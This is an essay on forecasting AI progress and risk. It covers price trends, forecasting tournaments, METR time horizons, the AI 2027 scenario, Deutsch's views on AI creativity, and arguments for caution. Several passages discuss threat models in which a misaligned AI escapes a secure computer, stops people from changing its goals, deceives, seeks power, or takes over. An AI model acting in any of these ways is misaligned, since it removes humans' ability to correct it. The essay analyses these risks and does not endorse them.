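Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in the underlying technology. Falling costs and growing capabilities make the next innovation cheaper to try, so more people try, which keeps the trend going. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the magazine *Technology Review* had done poorly at picking breakthroughs. It similarly recommends watching for rapid improvement in things like electronic components, and paying less attention to new science.

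The 80% probably overstates how much of computing's future Kahn and Wiener foresaw. Businesses were already using computers in 1967, and their use could have become pervasive in many ways. The experts also judged only what was on the list, so the figure leaves out the inventions Kahn and Wiener never thought of, which are the ones Popper's argument is about.

### Falling prices

If trends made computing predictable, a forecaster might do better to predict the trend and ignore the inventions. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for predicting cost trends on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They fitted each formula to the data up to a given past year, then compared its forecasts with the actual costs in later years.

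The best formula was Wright's law, which holds that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Moore's law, in the general form that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as good. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but gave bad forecasts.

Wright's law and Moore's law gave similar results because production of most of these technologies grew at a roughly steady rate. If people deliberately stopped making a technology, Moore's law implies that its cost would keep falling, while Wright's law implies that it would stop falling. Someone who wants to slow a technology down needs to know which law is right, but these data can't show that.

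Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors in such forecasts are likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of the price changes each year by a fixed amount (the trend) plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises a product's price by 20% this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

If a forecaster uses *m* years of past price changes to predict prices *τ* years ahead, and the shocks are independent, the average squared error grows in proportion to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*. The first term comes from new shocks accumulating. The second comes from estimating the trend from limited data, because a small mistake in the slope causes a larger error the further ahead the forecast goes. With five years of data, the typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times the typical error one year ahead.

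Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each using only the previous few years of prices. The errors grew with the forecasting horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so the shocks aren't independent. Once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well.

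Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Over the previous three decades, the price had fallen by about 10% a year, with typical shocks of about 15%. The method's central forecast for 2030 is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or about 15 cents. The full version of the error formula gives a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.18. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

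By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling solar panels for about 10 cents a watt. The central forecast for that year was 27 cents, but the actual price was still within the forecast's 95% range. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison in which models based on past trends predicted the costs of energy technologies better than experts did.

Popper would object that a trend can stop. Farmer and Lafond answer that some of their 53 trends did break, and that the forecast errors they measured include those cases. Forecasters did not need to know what solar engineers would invent, so knowledge can grow at a fairly predictable rate even when its content is unpredictable.

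This answer has limits. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster starting early in the period couldn't have known which those would be. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. For decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. The method also predicts only prices. A forecaster in 2013 could have expected cheap solar panels without knowing which countries would put tariffs on them.

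### Forecasting tournaments

In a study that began in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts and found that on average they hardly beat simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change. In tournaments from 2011 to 2015, he and his colleagues identified *superforecasters*, people who did much better year after year. But most of the tournament questions were about events less than about a year away. The experts in Tetlock's earlier study had done little better than chance on questions about events five years away.

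In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran the tournament that produced the median estimates of 3% and 0.38% for extinction by AI before 2100. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers spent months making forecasts, first alone and then in teams, and trying to persuade each other. They also estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The experts' median was 12%, and the superforecasters' was about 2%.

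Nobody can grade those answers yet, but in 2025 the institute graded some of the short-run forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI. Participants had forecast the best scores AI systems would reach on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. They had also forecast whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

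Four questions are a small sample, and they aren't independent, because a single mistake about the speed of AI progress would make the forecasts on all four wrong. And while the participants underestimated AI progress, they overestimated how quickly hydrogen made with renewable energy would get cheaper.

Yudkowsky did better on the olympiad. He had given AI at least a 16% chance of a gold medal by 2025, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had said 8%. The result favors Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by two to one and over the superforecasters' by about seven to one, though all of them thought a gold medal unlikely. This is a success for someone who warns of catastrophe, but it is one event. Olympiad problems also have known solutions, so a forecaster who expected a gold medal in 2025 could still have doubted that AI would soon settle famous open problems, as it did in 2026.

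### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models improve smoothly as the size of the model, the amount of training text and the computing power used in training increase. They measured a model's *loss*, which is roughly how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Each tenfold increase in computing power, if used efficiently, reduced the loss by about 11%. Researchers call regularities like this *scaling laws*.

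Scaling laws give conditional predictions of the kind Popper approved of, such as that a model will have about a certain loss if it is trained with a certain amount of computing power. OpenAI used one to predict the loss of GPT-4 from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind corrected the laws, showing that Kaplan's team had recommended models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They then trained a model a quarter the size of an earlier one, on much more text and with about the same computing power, and it did better.

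But a forecaster who knew a future model's loss would not know what the model could do. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how AI systems would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual figure was 50.3%. The scaling laws were already public, but they didn't imply that a model with somewhat lower loss would be so much better at mathematics once its developers had trained it on mathematical texts and let it work through problems step by step.

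### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well they do tasks closer to useful work. It hires skilled people to do software tasks and times them, then gives the same tasks to AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the system should succeed half the time. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

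*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the best systems' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. In November 2026 METR published new measurements with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling every 3.6 months.

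A forecaster who extended the seven-month doubling trend by 19 months from April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, would have predicted a time horizon of about 12 hours for November 2026. If she had assumed a doubling every four months, roughly the pace since 2024, she would have predicted about 49 hours, close to the 40 hours of a work week. Extending the trend worked well only if she chose the right period of data, and she couldn't have known which to choose from the numbers alone.

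*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated the pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using much of their computing power for the kind of training behind the recent gains. The reason was sensible and specific, but the pace had not slowed by November. The doubling time was then 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year.

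Measurements of AI time horizons are less reliable than price data. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered its estimates for some recent systems by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means progress can speed up or slow down even while the doubling time stays constant.

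The trend also mainly covers tasks whose results a computer can check. For its November update, METR added tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Choosing a research direction needs this sort of judgment, and nobody yet has a long record of AI's progress at it to forecast from.

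### Grading *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues (2025) set out a month-by-month path to superintelligence. The scenario is a harder test of forecasting than a single trend because it combines dozens of forecasts. They called 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though each of them thought it more likely than not to arrive later than 2027. Hall objected to their assumptions about how machines create knowledge, but readers can check the scenario's dated predictions without resolving that objection.

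In early 2026 the authors graded the predictions for 2025 themselves. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the things they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. Some of the results were:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
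| $18 billion in yearly revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation by June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| The leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined the predictions. They averaged over categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. They also found an error in their published graph of future time horizons. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph, but slightly ahead of the pace their model actually implied.

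The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved them earlier because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. They revised their forecasts again in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used a new estimate by METR to calculate that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's best human researchers, unless people deliberately slowed development.

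In the same month, AI was behind the scenario on another measure. In one version of the scenario's model, AI could complete tasks of about three work weeks, at 80% success, by the end of 2026. METR's November figure was about one work week, and its usual standard is lower, at 50% success. A scenario can be too fast in one respect and too slow in another, so a single grade for the whole scenario doesn't mean much.

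Critics who expected slower progress also have a mixed record. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the scenario's models before publication and predicted that superhuman programmers would arrive later than the scenario projected, because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that the scenario had felt farfetched at the time but that many of its specific predictions now seemed "scarily close" to reality.

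### Too fast or too slow

For most of the twentieth century people expected too much of AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That year the mathematician I. J. Good, who first described an "intelligence explosion", thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Kahn and Wiener's list erred in the same direction, as did Yudkowsky's prediction that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010.

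Since about 2020, forecasts of what AI systems can do have more often been too cautious than too bold, as in Steinhardt's survey and the 2022 tournament. Skeptics have made some of the worst mistakes. The psychologist Gary Marcus published an article titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. Grey and Segerie write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect.

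Forecasts of AI have been both too high and too low. In a survey that *AI 2027* cites, forecasters expected the best system to score 88% on the bug-fixing test by the end of 2025, and it scored 81%. The same forecasters predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. The State of AI Report makes about ten predictions each year for the following twelve months and then grades them. Of 69 predictions, it graded 33 as right and 13 as partly right.

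People who warn about AI have also overestimated the harm from particular systems. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that would now seem very weak, because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had predicted the technology's progress well enough to worry about it, but had poorly predicted how people would use this model.

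Predicting faster AI progress across the board wouldn't correct all the recent errors, because it would have improved forecasts for the olympiad but worsened those for the bug-fixing test. Long-range forecasts are also unstable. In surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the date by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. A policy shouldn't depend on such a forecast being accurate to within a decade when it can move by 13 years in one year.

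### From capability to catastrophe

An estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed many minds in November 2026. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

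Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) concluded that AI might be less than a year from improving itself without people. He added that if this happened so quickly, it would be "likely to cause everyone to die". His timing extends a trend that METR tried to measure. Whether everyone would die depends on what goals such systems would have and whether anybody could stop them, and METR's estimate of speed covers neither.

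The step from faster research to superintelligence needs a separate argument. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says METR's report moved him strongly toward expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately toward expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. AI researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as ideas. A shortage of computing power has not prevented the doubling in speed so far, but it might limit progress later.

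In Carlsmith's argument, a successful capability forecast makes a large difference but leaves much uncertain. If each of his six premises has a probability of 80%, the probability of catastrophe is about 26%. If the first two turned out to be true, meaning that very capable systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them, and the other four stayed at 80%, the probability would rise to 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%. Anyone who was calm mainly because they thought such systems were a century away should take that increase seriously.

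We can't tell from a trend in task length whether those premises will become more or less likely as AI improves. They might become less likely if better systems also help people with alignment and defense, or more likely because faster progress leaves less time for both.

When the Forecasting Research Institute graded its tournament, it found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been on the short-run questions and how high they put the risk of extinction. People who forecast AI's progress correctly deserve some credit for understanding it, so if they had also held distinctive views about its dangers, their success might have been a reason to trust those views.

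## Whether AI systems create new knowledge, and what follows

In Deutsch's view, AI systems could finish longer tasks every few months without getting any closer to AGI. He thinks people are universal explainers, able to create any explanation that can be created, and that present AI systems are not. If he is right, scenarios in which today's systems become superintelligent leave out a discovery that nobody has made yet. Otherwise, Popper's argument applies to machines' future discoveries as well as people's.

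### Explaining and knowing

Deutsch argues that some program would make a computer think as a person does. The brain is a physical object, and he told Walker that a universal computer with enough time and memory can perform any computation that a physical object can. But he doesn't expect anyone to find that program before they understand how people create explanations. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science and society* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) quotes him comparing the hope of finding it without that understanding to the hope that skyscrapers will fly if people build them tall enough.

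Velthoven and Marcus think current AI models can calculate but can't explain why one theory is better than another, because developers train a model until its output resembles its data. They compare these models to physicists who use quantum theory to get the right numbers but refuse to ask what the theory means.

But evolution produced universal explainers before anybody understood explanation, so Deutsch needs a reason to think that training can't do the same.

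Deutsch also doesn't think all knowledge is explanatory. When Patel asked him about a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle, he answered that the cat is running a very sophisticated program from its genes. A wolf's genes likewise hold a vast amount of knowledge, which lets it chase a rabbit through a forest it has never seen, but the wolf can't tell a story about the chase. So evolution creates knowledge without explaining anything. An AI system might do the same, which means a discovery by AI would not, on its own, refute Deutsch.

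### Free ideas and fixed goals

Deutsch claimed that a creative machine can't be obedient. Pinker disagreed, arguing that its ideas could be free while its goals were fixed. He meant "goal" only in the sense that a thermostat has one, as a state the system acts to bring about. Deutsch said a thermostat is a good example of a system that isn't creative, because a creative system always has to deal with conflicting goals. The editor of the book that included Deutsch's 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* summarized the essay as a plea to leave AGI free to conjecture, and added that several other contributors would consider this dangerous.

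Pinker objected that Deutsch's argument seemed to imply that anyone who wanted a better medicine would have to build a robot and let it run amok. Even chess has more possible positions than any computer could examine, so he thought a machine with complete freedom might well do worse than one with a task. Deutsch wasn't sure complete freedom would be better either. He said society doesn't give creative people complete freedom, but relies on traditions of criticism.

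The two men therefore agree more than they seemed to. Both accept that a creative mind can work under constraints, but they disagree about whether engineers can simply give it goals or somebody has to persuade it to adopt them.

### Altman's question

On September 24, 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was on stage in Berlin when his host surprised him by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford, according to Telecomlive's *Would that be enough to convince you*. Altman asked whether it would count if GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, and could tell the story of how it did so, including "why it decided to work on that", although its output still looked like a language model's (quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*). Deutsch answered "I think it would, yes," as quoted in SlashGear's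 *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

This answer is surprising because Deutsch, according to The One Percent Rule, has argued that no behavioral test for AGI exists, since nobody can tell by watching a program how much of its knowledge it created and how much came from its input. Altman's example avoids most of that problem. Nobody has a theory of quantum gravity, so the solution can't be in the input. The story matters too, because Deutsch thinks that human thinking is primarily about "choosing motivations" (quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*).

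Windows Central objected that a system might solve quantum gravity and still be poor at many other things. Deutsch's answer to a question from Patel also addresses this objection. Patel had asked about the 21–24% of American adults who, in one survey, couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that, brain defects aside, they lacked certain knowledge and the wish to acquire it, just as Brett Hall could learn Mandarin but will never want to enough. This answer also helps Deutsch's opponents, because if such gaps don't show that a person isn't a universal explainer, an AI system's gaps are weak evidence that it isn't one.

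### Three results in mathematics

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, even 1.001, the count stays below *n* to that power once *n* is large enough. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some exponent above 1. The mathematician Will Sawin then improved the result, showing that the exponent can be greater than 1.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA).

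Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the disproof a milestone in AI mathematics. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) also quotes Daniel Litt, who said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture states that a map defined by polynomials can be reversed by another such map whenever a certain measure of how the first map stretches space is the same everywhere and isn't zero. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that anyone can check the counterexample very quickly, but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

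Then on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the standard estimate. Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

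Nobody can yet read the claimed proof in any useful sense. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge called his attempt an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

When Gowers posted about the Erdős result, Deutsch commented "Amazing." Shapira had publicly challenged Deutsch to say whether the result was new knowledge, and complained in a livestream on May 22, *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, that one word didn't answer the question. Hall had earlier debated Shapira and maintained that AI doesn't create new knowledge. Deutsch's comment doesn't show whether he still agrees with Hall, since he could find the result amazing and still consider the AI a tool.

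### A defense of Deutsch

A defender of Deutsch could point out that people chose the problems in all three cases. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, said that the company's model Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. But people also create knowledge by solving problems that others posed. Andrew Wiles, for example, proved Fermat's Last Theorem after mathematicians had been trying to for more than 350 years.

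Wiles did at least decide to spend years on Fermat's Last Theorem. AI has shown a small sign of something similar. Before the November proof, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when asked to, but had reached a different new result along the way. Claude then offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a number theorist check it. Picking out a publishable result that nobody requested is less than choosing a research program, but more than producing what a prompt asked for.

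The defender could also say that the models only recombined what people already knew. The MAA notes that OpenAI's model used known ideas and approaches, and added the assumption that Erdős was wrong and the persistence to keep going. It also notes that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity. Most human discoveries combine old ideas too. Hall objected that a Bayesian reasoner can only rank hypotheses already on its list. The list certainly included "Erdős was wrong", but not the arrangement of points that proved him wrong.

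A better defense is that a proof isn't always an explanation. The sum of the first few odd numbers is always a square. For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is 16. A computer could confirm this for the first million cases without showing why it is true. A drawing of a four-by-four square of dots does show why. The square consists of one corner dot wrapped in L-shaped layers of 3, 5 and 7 dots, and each larger square adds a layer with the next odd number of dots.

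The Riemann proof covers every case, unlike the computer's million cases, but for now people understand almost as little about why the result holds. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that the real product of mathematical work is understanding, and that proofs of the kind machines produce were always its residue. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the code to take years. If mathematicians manage it, they may find that the explanation was in the code from the start. It would still be unclear how much of it came from Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search for months, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

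This defense works much less well for the Erdős result. Mathematicians read that argument, and Sawin improved on it within weeks, which would have been hard if no one understood it. Even if the defense succeeds, it protects only the claim about explanations. Popper's argument is about knowledge that nobody had before, and all three results qualify.

### What would refute him

If Deutsch's followers can say after every new result that the knowledge was already in the input, then no result could count against them, which Popper would have disliked. Deutsch avoids this charge because he accepted Altman's test, but the test has problems.

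A language model, like a person, can produce a plausible story about how it did something whether or not the story is true. A record made during the work would be better evidence, and OpenAI released an abridged one for the Erdős result. Shapira and his producer described it as about 150 pages in which the model considers one approach after another. Quantum gravity is also an extremely hard test. Every physicist who has tried to solve it has failed, and Deutsch doesn't conclude that physicists aren't universal explainers.

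A fairer test might be to train a model only on texts written before 1911 and ask it why Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. If the model answered that mass curves space and time, and could say what was wrong with the rival explanations, it couldn't have copied the answer from Einstein, who published it in 1915. A success would be very strong evidence against the view that such systems only remix what they were trained on. A failure would prove little, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use.

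Deutsch resists the idea that creativity comes in degrees, or works in some areas and not others. Patel suggested this with the cat, and it fits the record in mathematics fairly well. Thomas Bloom, who tracks solutions to Erdős's problems, told Physics World in May that AI does much better at some kinds of mathematics than others, and that as far as he knew it had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract field. A system that explains some things and not others would fit neither of Deutsch's two categories, tool and person.

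### Unpredictable machines

If AI systems create knowledge, not even their developers can know in advance everything they will discover. This is true even if the systems are not universal explainers, because discoveries without explanations can also change what happens next.

If AI systems can create new knowledge, both assurances of safety and forecasts of doom are harder to support. Suppose a developer tests a model and finds that it can't break out of a secure computer. The test covers only the methods the model had at the time, and the model might invent another next month. Deutsch would like safety standards for AI to work as they do for driverless cars, but engineers can meet such a standard only if they know roughly what the machine will do. A system that makes discoveries is harder to certify, even if it is only a tool. Forecasters of doom also can't know what a superintelligence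 would invent, or what defenses other AI systems would come up with, so they have to base their case on goals rather than particular inventions.

In mathematics, people can get around part of the problem. They can trust the Riemann proof without understanding it because experts had carefully vetted a short, exact statement of the hypothesis and a computer could check every step that led to it. Nobody has such a statement of what it would mean for an economic policy to turn out well. Outside mathematics, people may often have to choose between acting on advice they can't check and waiting until they can.

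AI discoveries could also speed up both defenses and dangers. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) mentions two AI-derived results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, that Anthropic published in July. A weakness in a code helps whoever finds it first, whether thieves or the code's designers. But the designers then have to get everyone to switch to a new code, and AI may not speed that up as much as the discovery. Pinker made a related point to Walker about medicine, that however quickly a machine comes up with a treatment, somebody still has to run the clinical trials. Someone who wants to do harm can skip the trials but may still have to build and test a weapon.

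The 2026 results also pose a problem for Deutsch's claim that a creative system can't be obedient. OpenAI's model was free enough in its ideas to work on the assumption that Erdős was wrong, yet it kept to the problem it had been given. Deutsch must either deny that this was creativity or accept that a creative system can be obedient. This makes Pinker's view look more plausible. However, a mathematical problem seldom gives a system any reason to question its task, so the results are little evidence of how a system would behave when running a company, where goals constantly conflict. Nor are they a reason to worry less about alignment, since a system can be very creative in pursuing a fixed goal that is wrong.

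### A ceiling on intelligence

If Deutsch is right that other minds could exceed ours only in speed and memory, no idea is beyond human understanding. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that extraterrestrials might grasp ideas as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch told Patel that any special hardware they had would just be another computer, so people could add the same abilities to their own brains.

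That shows people could run the extraterrestrials' program, but running a program is different from understanding what it does. Given enough time and paper, a clerk could check every line of the Riemann proof by hand and still have no idea why the theorem is true. Deutsch needs the further claim that any explanation can be broken into steps that people can grasp. Students now learn quantum mechanics that baffled the physicists of 1900, which gives the claim some support but doesn't prove that it will always hold.

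Even if the ceiling is real, speed and memory are a very large exception to it. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person gets through a year of thought in under nine hours. If a written version of the Riemann proof ran to 250,000 pages, a mathematician reading 50 pages a day would need nearly 14 years to finish it. People might be able to understand everything in a plan of that length and still be unable to read it in time to respond within a month.

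Deutsch expects people to speed up their own thinking too, though so far developers can add processors to an AI system but not to a brain. The closest people can come is working with an AI, and Alpöge's proof is good evidence that this can help. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the attempt Anthropic reported in August, and the proof came after months of expert guidance. In chess, strong players working with programs could still beat programs playing alone for a while after Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, but today a human partner adds almost nothing. In mathematics, human help may already matter less for some kinds of problem, because most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

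## Whether caution keeps or loses the chance to correct mistakes

If nobody can know everything an AI system will discover, nobody can know every mistake people will make with it, so it matters a lot whether they can correct those mistakes. Deutsch and Yudkowsky agree on this. In an imaginary conversation in *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch's Socrates wonders whether there is only one moral imperative, not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would destroy those means along with everyone who could use them. Deutsch thinks a society can also lose them by holding back the growth of knowledge.

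### Piecemeal engineering

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper advised reformers to practice *piecemeal social engineering*, making a limited change, seeing what it does, and adjusting or undoing it. His examples included a new tax and a reform of the criminal law, and he considered even opening a shop a social experiment. He contrasted this with *utopian engineering*, the attempt to rebuild a whole society according to a plan. Popper thought it was very hard to learn from very big mistakes. When everything changes at once, nobody can tell which measure caused which result, and planners who are fully committed to a blueprint tend to silence people who complain about it.

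Someone who wants to build AGI quickly can cite Popper's advice. They can argue that developers release a model somewhat more capable than the last one, users find its faults, and the developers fix them, whereas a worldwide ban would impose one untested policy on everybody. An opponent can cite Popper just as easily, because a superintelligence might change the economy, warfare and government within a few years. Building one would then be the largest social experiment anyone has tried, and people might be unable to reverse it.

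Applying Popper's advice requires knowing how big the next step is and how long people will have to study its results. A few months between models may be enough for a software company to find bugs, but a government needs longer to learn how a model has affected employment. If developers take the next small step before anyone has seen the effects of the last one, the steps add up to one large experiment. So Popper's advice fits gradual development with gaps between steps better than either a race or a permanent ban.

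### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He thinks the problem can be solved, and that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would contain fairly simple methods that work. But scientists usually find such methods through failed attempts, and here the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

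In their book, he and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. They can often send new software, but only while the probe can still receive it. In November 1982 controllers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars an update meant to improve how it charged its batteries. The update overwrote the data the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and they never heard from it again. The mistake was small, but it broke the link they needed to correct it. A misaligned system that could stop people from changing its goals would create the same problem.

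Researchers can still practice on weaker systems first. Yudkowsky doubts that the lessons will carry over to stronger ones, since a system too weak to take over has little reason to try and may behave differently once it can succeed. Christiano answered him the same month in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that people must succeed on the first critical try, but argued that they can still learn something useful from earlier experiments and failures. For example, researchers can deliberately provoke deception or power-seeking in a weaker system and see which remedies work.

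Christiano seems right about this, but his reply assumes that researchers have enough time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he was predicting that AIs might take over within 6–12 months, and that he called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. The two positions are consistent, because if people learn alignment by practicing on weaker systems, they need to finish before the stronger ones arrive.

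### Betting everything

Alexander is usually impatient with people who hold technology back. He joked in Astral Codex Ten that American society was designed to excel at strangling innovation, and now faced a problem that only obstructionists and overactive regulators could solve. In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), he treats new technologies as bets that are favorable on average, and thinks society should take most of them. He makes an exception for AI because a gambler should never stake everything, even on a very good bet.

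Suppose a gambler has a 75% chance of doubling whatever she stakes and a 25% chance of losing it. If she stakes all her money ten times in a row, she will on average end up with about 58 times what she started with. But that average comes entirely from the 5.6% of cases in which she wins every time, and in the rest she ends up with nothing. If she instead follows the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes, she stakes half her money each time. Her wealth then typically grows by about 14% a round, and she can keep playing after a loss.

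The rule is a good reason not to take one existential gamble after another. It helps less with a single gamble, partly because a superintelligence that might kill everyone puts all of humanity at stake, and nobody can choose to bet only half. The rule also depends on the money the gambler keeps back being safe, and Deutsch would deny that people are safe if they refuse to bet.

The philosopher Hans Jonas defended a stricter rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when a technology could affect the survival of humanity, people should give the bad prognosis priority over the good one. Like Popper, he thought that people can't foresee the long-term effects of their actions. But he concluded that they should therefore hold back, because their power to act had outgrown their power to predict. Evolution can withstand many mistakes because it takes small steps, while modern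 technology takes large ones. Jonas also thought that people choose the first step freely but that each step makes the next harder to refuse.

He also made a moral argument. A person may gamble with their own property, and sometimes with other people's, but nobody may risk humanity's existence to make life better. He allowed an exception for a leader who risks everything to prevent a supreme evil, such as the destruction of the nation.

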